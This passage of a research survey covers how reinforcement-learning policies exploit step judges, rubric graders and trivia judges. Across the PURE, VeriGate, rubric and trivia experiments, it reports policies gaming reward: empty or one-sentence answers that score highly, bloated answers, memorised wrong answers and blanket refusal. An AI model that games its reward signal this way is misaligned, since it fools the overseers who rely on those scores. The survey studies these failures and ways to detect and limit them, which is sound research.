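sum credit(t) = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a method called PURE that uses the lowest score instead. If *w* is the lowest-scoring step, then

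min credit(t) = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst one's score. Later steps receive nothing. Suppose a solution has four steps and the third is wrong:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sum credit | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Min credit | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

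Suppose the policy starts with two extra steps of empty planning, and the judge wrongly gives each a score of 0.9. The first step's sum credit rises to 3.0, but its min credit stays at −0.7. Every false acceptance adds to the total under the sum rule, so the policy can keep raising its credit by writing more such steps. The min rule is affected only if the judge wrongly accepts the worst step. For example, if the judge had given the incorrect third step 0.7, the min credit of all four steps would have been 0.5.

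However, the min rule increases the effect of false rejections. If the judge gives −0.7 to one correct step in an otherwise well-scored solution, the first step's credit may still be positive under the sum rule, but it is −0.7 under the min rule.

In practice, PURE approximates the min rule by giving low scores much more weight and then adding as usual:

adjusted score = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−r_n/T)]

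As T gets smaller, this gets closer to the true minimum. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1 in training. They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution whose first three steps only plan the work and whose later steps contain errors. Summing the judge's scores gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every later step a negative credit. Training on these credits would teach the policy to plan and then stop. With the adjusted scores and T set to 1, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

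### Three ways to please a step judge

Cheng and colleagues trained their own judge on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. They describe three failures:

- **Thinking without solving.** Under the sum rule, the policy wrote planning steps and never worked the problem.
- **One enormous step.** One version of the method subtracted the other answers' average score at every step, which penalised answers with more steps. The policy learned to put everything into a single step.
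- **No steps at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge reads from left to right and scores a step without knowing whether anything follows, and it gave these outputs high scores.

With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the larger mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the min rule, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly better than the 48.3% from training on answer keys alone, and took about 30% as many steps to learn. Those figures come from the best saved version of each model. When training continued with the judge alone, the policy began to exploit it at step 270, and every run without answer keys eventually did the same.

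Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average rose only about half a point over the judge alone. The two other base models also scored 2 to 3 points higher with the added answer keys, so the gain may be real, but the evidence for stability is stronger.

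### Success falls while the score rises

A similar divergence appears outside mathematics. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play a text game about household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A judge scored each action. It was trained on recorded games, with each action's label based on how often games that included it ended in success. With a judge trained on 10,000 games, the game-playing model's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while its process reward on validation tasks kept rising.

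Choudhury suggests that the decline occurs because the policy drifts away from the games the judge was trained on, or because the judge was trained on too few games. To study the second possibility, he also trained judges on 70,000 games, but the paper plots process reward against success only for the judge trained on fewer games. It therefore does not establish how much the extra data delayed or reduced the decline.

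Some indirect evidence suggests that more data helps. In another run with 10,000 games, success fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. When Choudhury mixed in estimates based on 70,000 games by an older policy, success rose steadily to 82%. Adding these estimates changed the content of the reward as well as the amount of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more data.

Retraining the judge on the latest policy's games had a clearer benefit. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Gupta and Joshi report a related finding from mathematics, that a fixed step judge becomes less accurate as training proceeds. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one remedy, PRIME, which keeps updating the judge on the policy's new solutions and needs labels only for final answers.

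Choudhury also looked for a way to detect the decline without measuring success. He trained several judges on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores kept rising.

The most extreme divergence is in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with step scores as the only reward.

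One judge, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success at each step, and the policy's reward was the judge's score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained model, 0.641 for the trained model, and 0.472 for the trained model's solutions after rephrasing. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but did not make the answers correct.

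The other judge was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step in a solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This closely resembles the "no steps" failure in PURE. Taking the lowest score does not penalize a solution that makes no claims, because it contains no wrong step.

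These problems were so hard for such a small model that it would have solved few of them under any reward. The experiment shows that a policy can easily raise its step scores without learning mathematics, but it gives little evidence of how much ability a more capable policy would lose.

### Replacing the outcome check

The experiments in *VeriGate* used easier problems, on which the policy's accuracy had further to fall. They also used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but with its step scores multiplied together to give one reward for the whole solution. The table gives the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved after training under different rewards. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

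| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| Product of step scores, PRISM judge | 42.5 | 15.8 |
| Separate credit for each step | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| Answer check; product if every attempt fails | 71.0 | 39.6 |
| VeriGate: answer check; separate step credit if every attempt fails | 72.1 | 41.6 |

Replacing the answer check with the product of step scores cut the GSM8K score by more than half. The wrong solutions that the judge scored highly tended to be long and neatly structured, with recurring stock words. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored about the same with either method, at 92.0% with step scores and 92.3% with the answer check. Model size may not explain the difference, however, because training updated all of the smaller model's parameters but only a small set of added parameters in the larger one.

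### PRISM: fewer false acceptances at a price

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, tried to fix the judge itself. On PRMBench, another test of step judges, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of right ones. They trace this leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are labelled correct, although only 14% of the solutions are correct throughout, so training a judge to label steps one at a time biases it towards the "correct" label.

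Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs instead. Each pair contains a good and a bad next step for the same unfinished solution, and training lowers

loss = −log σ( r(good step) − r(bad step) )

PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 pairs of good and bad next steps. Treating later steps from the same solution as bad next steps brought the total to about 220,000. These later steps are relevant and often true, but they come too early.

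False acceptances fell to 47.1% and false rejections rose to 12.7%, so the judge's J for single steps improved from 0.26 to 0.40. The added pairs may have caused some of the extra false rejections, since they train the judge to reject true statements that skip ahead.

Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade. They prove that when a judge picks from many answers, false acceptances limit the final accuracy, while false rejections only increase the number of samples needed. But the proof considers each kind of error separately. As in the filtering example, the odds that an accepted answer is right depend on the ratio between the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, so when a judge makes both kinds of error, false rejections also lower the limit.

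Errors also accumulate over a long solution. If they were independent, a correct ten-step solution would pass at every step 65% of the time with the original judge, but only 26% of the time with PRISM. A solution with one wrong step among the ten would pass 47% of the time with the original judge and 14% with PRISM. Passing every step is therefore better evidence of correctness with PRISM, but J for whole solutions falls from 0.18 to 0.12. This shows that a judge that is better at assessing single steps can be worse at assessing whole solutions, although the calculation exaggerates the loss because graded scores carry more information than passes and failures.

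Using PRISM as the reward raised the policy's GSM8K result from 31.2% to 42.5%, recovering a little over a quarter of what the policy lost when step scores replaced the answer check. Results on two harder benchmarks fell slightly. Reducing the false acceptance rate by a third was not nearly enough to stop the policy from exploiting the judge.

### Consulting the judge only when every attempt fails

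VeriGate leaves the judge unchanged and limits when training uses its scores. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem. If some are right and some are wrong, training uses only the answer check. If all are right, there is no update. If all are wrong, GRPO would normally make no update either, so VeriGate uses the step scores to decide which parts of the failed attempts were better. Each step receives its sum credit relative to the group average.

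This recovered everything the policy had lost. It also improved on the answer check alone, raising the average score over six benchmarks by 3 points. The headline figure of about 20% makes the gain look larger because it averages the relative gains on the six, and most of it comes from one benchmark, where the score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

The judge still has considerable influence under this rule. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 46% of the training problems, and after one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO, it still failed every attempt on 40%. These are the hardest problems, and *VeriGate* reports that the judge's scores separate right from wrong solutions less well on harder problem sets. The judge's errors do limited damage because every attempt in such a group is wrong anyway, and once one succeeds, the answer check replaces the judge.

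### Whether finer labels are easier to exploit

One argument against step labels is that every additional step gives the judge another chance to make an error that the policy can exploit. The policy also decides how to divide its work into steps, so it can adapt to the rule that combines their scores. Adding the scores rewards extra steps that the judge scores highly, while taking the minimum rewards using few steps or none, since each additional step might lower the score. Multiplying scores below 1 should also favour short solutions, but in *VeriGate* the highly scored wrong solutions were longer than the others, so the judge's preference for orderly working evidently outweighed the penalty for length.

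In the closest thing to a direct test, however, finer credit was much less harmful. With the same judge and no answer check, the small policy in *VeriGate* scored 67.7% on GSM8K when each step received its own credit, but 31.2% when the scores were multiplied into one reward for the whole solution. This may be partly because *VeriGate* compares each step's credit with the average for the problem, so a habit that raises all the credits equally brings no advantage. This is one comparison with one small policy, but it suggests that the rule for combining scores matters more than the number of labels.

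Defenders of step labels argue that a correct outcome check can anchor them, because the policy must still get the answer right however highly the judge scores its steps. The results support this only when the check has enough influence. Answer keys for a tenth of the problems stabilised PURE under the min rule, but with the same keys and the sum rule, it collapsed at training step 25. *VeriGate* also tested adding the outcome reward to every step's score on every problem. Increasing the weight of the outcome reward did not consistently help and sometimes made the results worse, whereas letting the outcome reward overrule the judge worked well.

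A policy can exploit the reward even when the answer check is correct. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training remained stable for 360 steps. Then the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The check passed them, the step judge did not penalise the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive solutions as wrong helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

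This kind of anchor also requires an answer that a program can check. Many questions, including most requests for medical advice, do not have one.

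## Rubric criteria in medical and science answers

When a question has no checkable answer, the usual substitute is a rubric written for that question, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The criteria are the segments here, although most of them apply to the whole answer rather than to a particular passage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics and tracked how the judges' errors affected the policies. These errors were not introduced deliberately, unlike the biases that Wang and colleagues planted in a rubric judge.

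### The reward and the judges

Each criterion has a weight *w*, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge's verdict *g* is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is

reward = [sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of |w| over all criteria

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to naming the likely cause, 3 to advising a visit to a doctor and −2 to inventing a statistic. An answer that names the cause, omits the advice and invents no statistic earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. In the rubrics used for training, every weight was positive, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge accepted.

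Those rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection of about 110,000 automatically generated rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times with GRPO, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each subject. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training.

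To choose the two judges, they compared several candidates with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 questions in each subject. All figures are percentages:

| Judge | Wrongly accepts: medicine | Wrongly accepts: science | Wrongly rejects: medicine | Wrongly rejects: science | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
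| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

The paper calls the two kinds of error false-positive and false-negative rates. But the three figures for each judge and subject add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all verdicts and not the conditional rates that enter J. Converting them requires the share of criteria that the answers really met. By the panel's verdicts, this was roughly 30% in both subjects, which gives these approximate rates:

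| Judge | Subject | False acceptance | False rejection | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 7% | 11% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 8% | 8% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 15% | 23% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 28% | 15% | 0.57 |

In medicine, GPT-4o-mini was more likely to misjudge a met criterion than an unmet one, and it made more false acceptances than false rejections only because most criteria were unmet. Its J was well above zero in both medicine and science, so if its errors had been random, the policy would only have learned more slowly than it did with the strong judge.

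### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, each policy answered the same 300 test questions in its subject. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

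Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the judge accepts the first four at one check and the first nine at the next, which makes five new credits. If the panel unanimously accepts two of them, unanimously rejects two and splits on the fifth, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. The split verdict does not count as exploitation, even if two of the three panel members reject the criterion.

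Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's score for the policy kept rising, while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The strong judge's score also stayed close to the panel's.

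A majority of the panel rejected about 31% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted in the untrained policy's medical answers, so the false share of 39% at the first check is not far from the judge's ordinary error. The rise in that share is more informative, but it has two possible causes. The policy may be collecting more false credits, or it may be running out of real improvements, which would raise the false share even if the number of false credits stayed the same. The widening gap between the judge's score and the panel's suggests that false credits were accumulating.

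Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger policies higher scores. Each configuration had only one training run.

### Checks on other questions

HealthBench is a separate test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the 7-billion-parameter policies on 1,000 of its questions:

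| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its scores work out to 19%.) The policy trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its gain.

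Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a steeper decline. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger reference judge. On the hardest HealthBench questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the trained model rose to 72%, while the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the reference score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all false acceptances, and it wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria. Both groups include researchers at Scale AI, so the replication is not fully independent.

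They also tried a simple remedy, leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to look well organised, then earns nothing on some steps. With about half the criteria left out, the average reference score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores barely changed, so the remedy slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

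A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges on the same medical rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, so the policy could not earn credit for each criterion separately. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 0.339 on HealthBench, and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, which may have favoured the policy it had helped train, but the ranking of the policies stayed similar when an unrelated model regraded the answers.

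### Where the panel could be wrong

The panel is itself a set of models, so the exploitation rate measures disagreement with three models and not error as such. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion labels in each subject. The measure is macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so that the more common verdict does not dominate:

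| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' labels confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weakest judge here, but they do not show whether GPT-OSS-120B or the panel is more accurate. There is little reason to assume the panel is right when those two disagree, so some of the 15% to 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The comparison with the experts is also indirect, because it used other rubrics and answers by older models.

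Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because they count a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. This protects against one member's mistakes but not those that all three share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes because their errors are correlated.

None of this accounts for the main result. A panel with fixed faults could make the exploitation rate too high or too low throughout, but it would not easily make the rate rise steeply under one judge and stay flat under the other.

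### Three kinds of false acceptance

One criterion in the medical rubrics asks the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge can wrongly accept an answer on this criterion in three ways, which correspond to the categories that Mahmoud and colleagues found:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass but never mentions dilution.
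- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the explanation.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that the heart pumps more blood during pregnancy, and the judge accepts this because the topic is close enough.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version called "Vacuous Credit," in which judges give high scores to empty assurances or generic safety advice even when the required content is entirely missing.

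The three percentages come from 53,447 false credits across the four runs. The weak judge produced about seven times as many as the strong one, but the percentages were almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a basic difficulty in checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

The rubrics could also explain why the judges' mixes of errors look alike. About half of the rubrics' weight is on specific assertions like the one about plasma, and another 18% is on lists, such as naming at least three symptoms. Any judge would tend to make the same mistakes on these criteria. The sorting method may also have made the mixes look more alike than they were. GPT-5.4 summarised each error in one sentence, with instructions to describe only the logical structure and leave out the topic, and a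 smaller model then assigned the sentence to a category. If one judge tended to fail on drug doses, for example, this method would hide it.

All three kinds reward an answer for coming near the required content. At first, mentioning more of the relevant topics probably makes an answer better, so the habit would have a positive conditional advantage, in the sense used in the arithmetic experiments. Triggers of that kind led to a plateau in those experiments, much like the one in the medical run.

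### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write ten answers to each test question, and then compute how likely the same policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric:

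gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)] / number of tokens in the answer

The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. As it learns to meet the rubrics' criteria without seeing them, the gap moves toward zero. If it starts learning tricks that raise the judge's scores instead, the answers it writes without the rubric stop getting closer to the ones it writes with it, and the gap stops closing.

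The signal depends on those rubric-guided answers being good, which they were. Even before training, the panel scored them 0.75 in medicine, compared with 0.25 for the policy's ordinary answers. During training under the weak judge, their scores stayed between 0.79 and 0.83.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 training steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop earlier. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

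The benefit in these runs was therefore under two points. It could be larger in a run with a decline as steep as the one Yang and colleagues found in science, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that. The signal also depends on how the policy interprets the rubric. If it misinterprets a criterion, the gap can close while the answers remain wrong. If the criteria themselves are wrong, the gap shows only how well the policy has learned them.

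### A correct verdict on a faulty rubric

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can train a policy to write worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers to 500 questions from the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge, once using the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

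Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Medical test questions: before | After | HealthBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
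| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

In the earlier check, training with the strong judge raised the policy's official HealthBench score by almost half. But the HealthBench columns show that the same kind of training lowered the overall rating of the policy's answers to HealthBench questions. The official score also comes from a rubric, so it can reveal a judge's errors but is much less useful for finding what rubrics in general leave out.

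The decline probably happened because the training rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. About 90% of their weight was on the presence of facts, disclaimers or stylistic features, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As a policy met more of the presence criteria on a question, its answers tended to contain more false claims but not a higher proportion of false claims, as would be expected if it was simply making more claims.

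How bad the decline looks depends partly on the evaluators' instructions. In the comparison without a rubric, the models had instructions to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. A reader who wanted every possibility listed might have preferred the trained policy.

Judge errors made the decline in the overall rating worse. Training with the weak judge lowered it by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. The strong judge therefore removed more than half, but not all, of the decline in both subjects.

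*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a different kind of rubric. Rewarding Qwen3-4B only for covering a list of key points raised its coverage from 0.459 to 0.546, but the share of answers in which every sentence had support fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. When half of the reward depended on having no unsupported sentences, and a small part on relevance, coverage still reached 0.499 and the share of fully supported answers rose to 27.3%.

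### Combining the verdicts differently

Work from September 2026 on "protocol-level rubrics" attributes part of the problem to computing the reward as a weighted sum of the verdicts. An answer that misses the one decision that matters can then recover the lost points with unrequested advice. The proposed remedy is to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria.

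One rubric in that work is for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233, divided among four groups: emergency advice (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails a single emergency criterion of weight 10 loses 10 points under a weighted sum, but all 59 under the grouped reward.

The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy three times with each reward. "Appropriateness" is its score on physicians' criteria for whether an answer suits the situation, which it never saw in training, and "coverage" is its score on the full set of HealthBench criteria:

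| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method, which also rewrites each group as a short description of what would make an answer succeed or fail, recovered 38%. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score worked equally well, so most of the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Halving the maximum answer length under the weighted sum raised appropriateness by only about one point, so length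 alone did not cause the loss.

The effect varied by subject. In science, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. The protocol-level rubric regained 7.5 of those points, but grouping the original criteria regained only about 3. In creative writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

These experiments do not fully separate the rubric's faults from the judge's. A model from the same family as the training judge accepted many of the physicians' criteria that a stronger evaluator rejected. They disagreed in this way on 27.5% of the criteria for the untrained model's answers and about 45% after training with the weighted sum. Grouping may therefore have helped partly by reducing the reward from false acceptances, since a false acceptance adds nothing to the score unless the rest of the group also passes. The min rule for reasoning steps has the same advantage,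 but with either method a single false rejection can cancel the credit for everything grouped with it.

The contents of the rubric still matter. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did. This criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected. Even with both changes, the policy remained 11 points below the untrained model.

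## Trivia questions: what a judge knows and what it doubts

The effect of a wrong label on the policy is much easier to trace with trivia questions than with medical questions, where one answer can earn credit on dozens of criteria. The policy answers a trivia question in a few words and receives one verdict, so the whole answer is a single labelled segment. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used trivia questions to find out which of a judge's verdicts affect a policy's answers to questions it never trained on. Their 814 training runs used two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

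### The reward and the cut

The policy either answers a question or says "I don't know":

reward = 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know"

With a correct grader, answering increases the expected reward only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three public datasets (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open), with about 750 other questions for testing. A strong penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

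"Grader" here means anything that supplies the verdicts, whether or not it is a model:

- The answer key compares the answer with a list of reference answers.
- Five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters see only the question and the answer.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, also judges without a reference answer.
- One of the five judges, Qwen3.5-9B, also has a version that sees the reference answer.
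- Other graders use no judge during training, and some of these have errors that the experimenters placed by hand.

Each of the five judges estimates the probability that an answer is correct and accepts the answer only if that probability reaches a threshold, called the cut. At the default cut of 0.5, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and most of the policies trained with them hardly ever said "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At a third setting, the "key-matched" cut, the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

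The table shows the Qwen judge's error rates on Llama's answers to PopQA questions. The last two columns follow from those rates.

| Cut | Probability required | False acceptance | False rejection | J | Answering pays above this chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 49% | 13% | 0.38 | 3% |
| Key-matched | 0.80 | 18% | 26% | 0.56 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.94 | 6% | 42% | 0.52 | 85% |
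| 35% | 0.98 | 2% | 56% | 0.42 | Never |

The last column treats the errors as random. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, *a* the false acceptance rate and *f* the false rejection rate, answering earns p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a on average. This is more than 0.5 when

p > (0.5 − a)/J

In the code experiments, random errors with a positive J mostly slowed learning. On trivia questions, they also change which behavior is best rewarded, because "I don't know" always gets the same reward. If a judge randomly rejects more than half of all right answers, the policy gets the most reward by refusing every question, even though the judge's J is clearly positive. Yue and Vance added random rejections to the answer key in 91 runs, at rates from 20% to 70%, and in 17 of them the policy ended up refusing nearly every question.

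Llama still answered 39% of new PopQA questions after training with the Qwen judge at the 35% cut, because that judge's rejections were not random. Nor were they mainly due to gaps in its knowledge. When Yue and Vance asked the judge the TriviaQA questions, it answered correctly in 67% to 81% of the cases where it had rejected a correct answer. A judge this strict rejects many answers it rates as probably correct.

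### Rewarded mistakes stay with their question

On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The policy had memorised particular wrong answers that its judge rewarded.

A test with an artificial grader shows the same thing more cleanly. The grader accepted right answers and a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong ones. After the policy trained against it, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is what chance would give.

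Memorising depended on repetition. When the policy saw each question twice instead of once, the share of its wrong training answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 points. Another 100 training steps without extra repetition added 3 points at most.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation from mathematics training. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change an update makes to the policy's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. Errors specific to one problem push the policy in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while errors that follow a shared rule add up.

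Wilson and colleagues compared the expected update under various faulty labels with the update under correct ones. Their measure is 1 when the two updates point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left it at about 1. Flipping the same share according to answer length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31% that way lowered it to −0.13. These figures describe single updates to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They warn that errors could still accumulate when the same problems recur, as happened with the memorised trivia answers.

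A policy trained with a lenient judge never learns to abstain, so it still gives more wrong answers on new questions. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions after training with the Qwen judge at the default cut, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85 was a poor substitute for a stricter cut. With the higher reward and the lenient Qwen judge, the Qwen policy abstained half as often as it did with the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

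The 3-point figure compares one judge with the others, so it also leaves out mistakes that all the judges accept. When the judges were compared with graders that made random errors, about 26% of the effect on training questions reappeared on new ones, instead of 9%. Most of that shared part came from the form of the answer or the kind of question.

### Thirty-two samples and a vote

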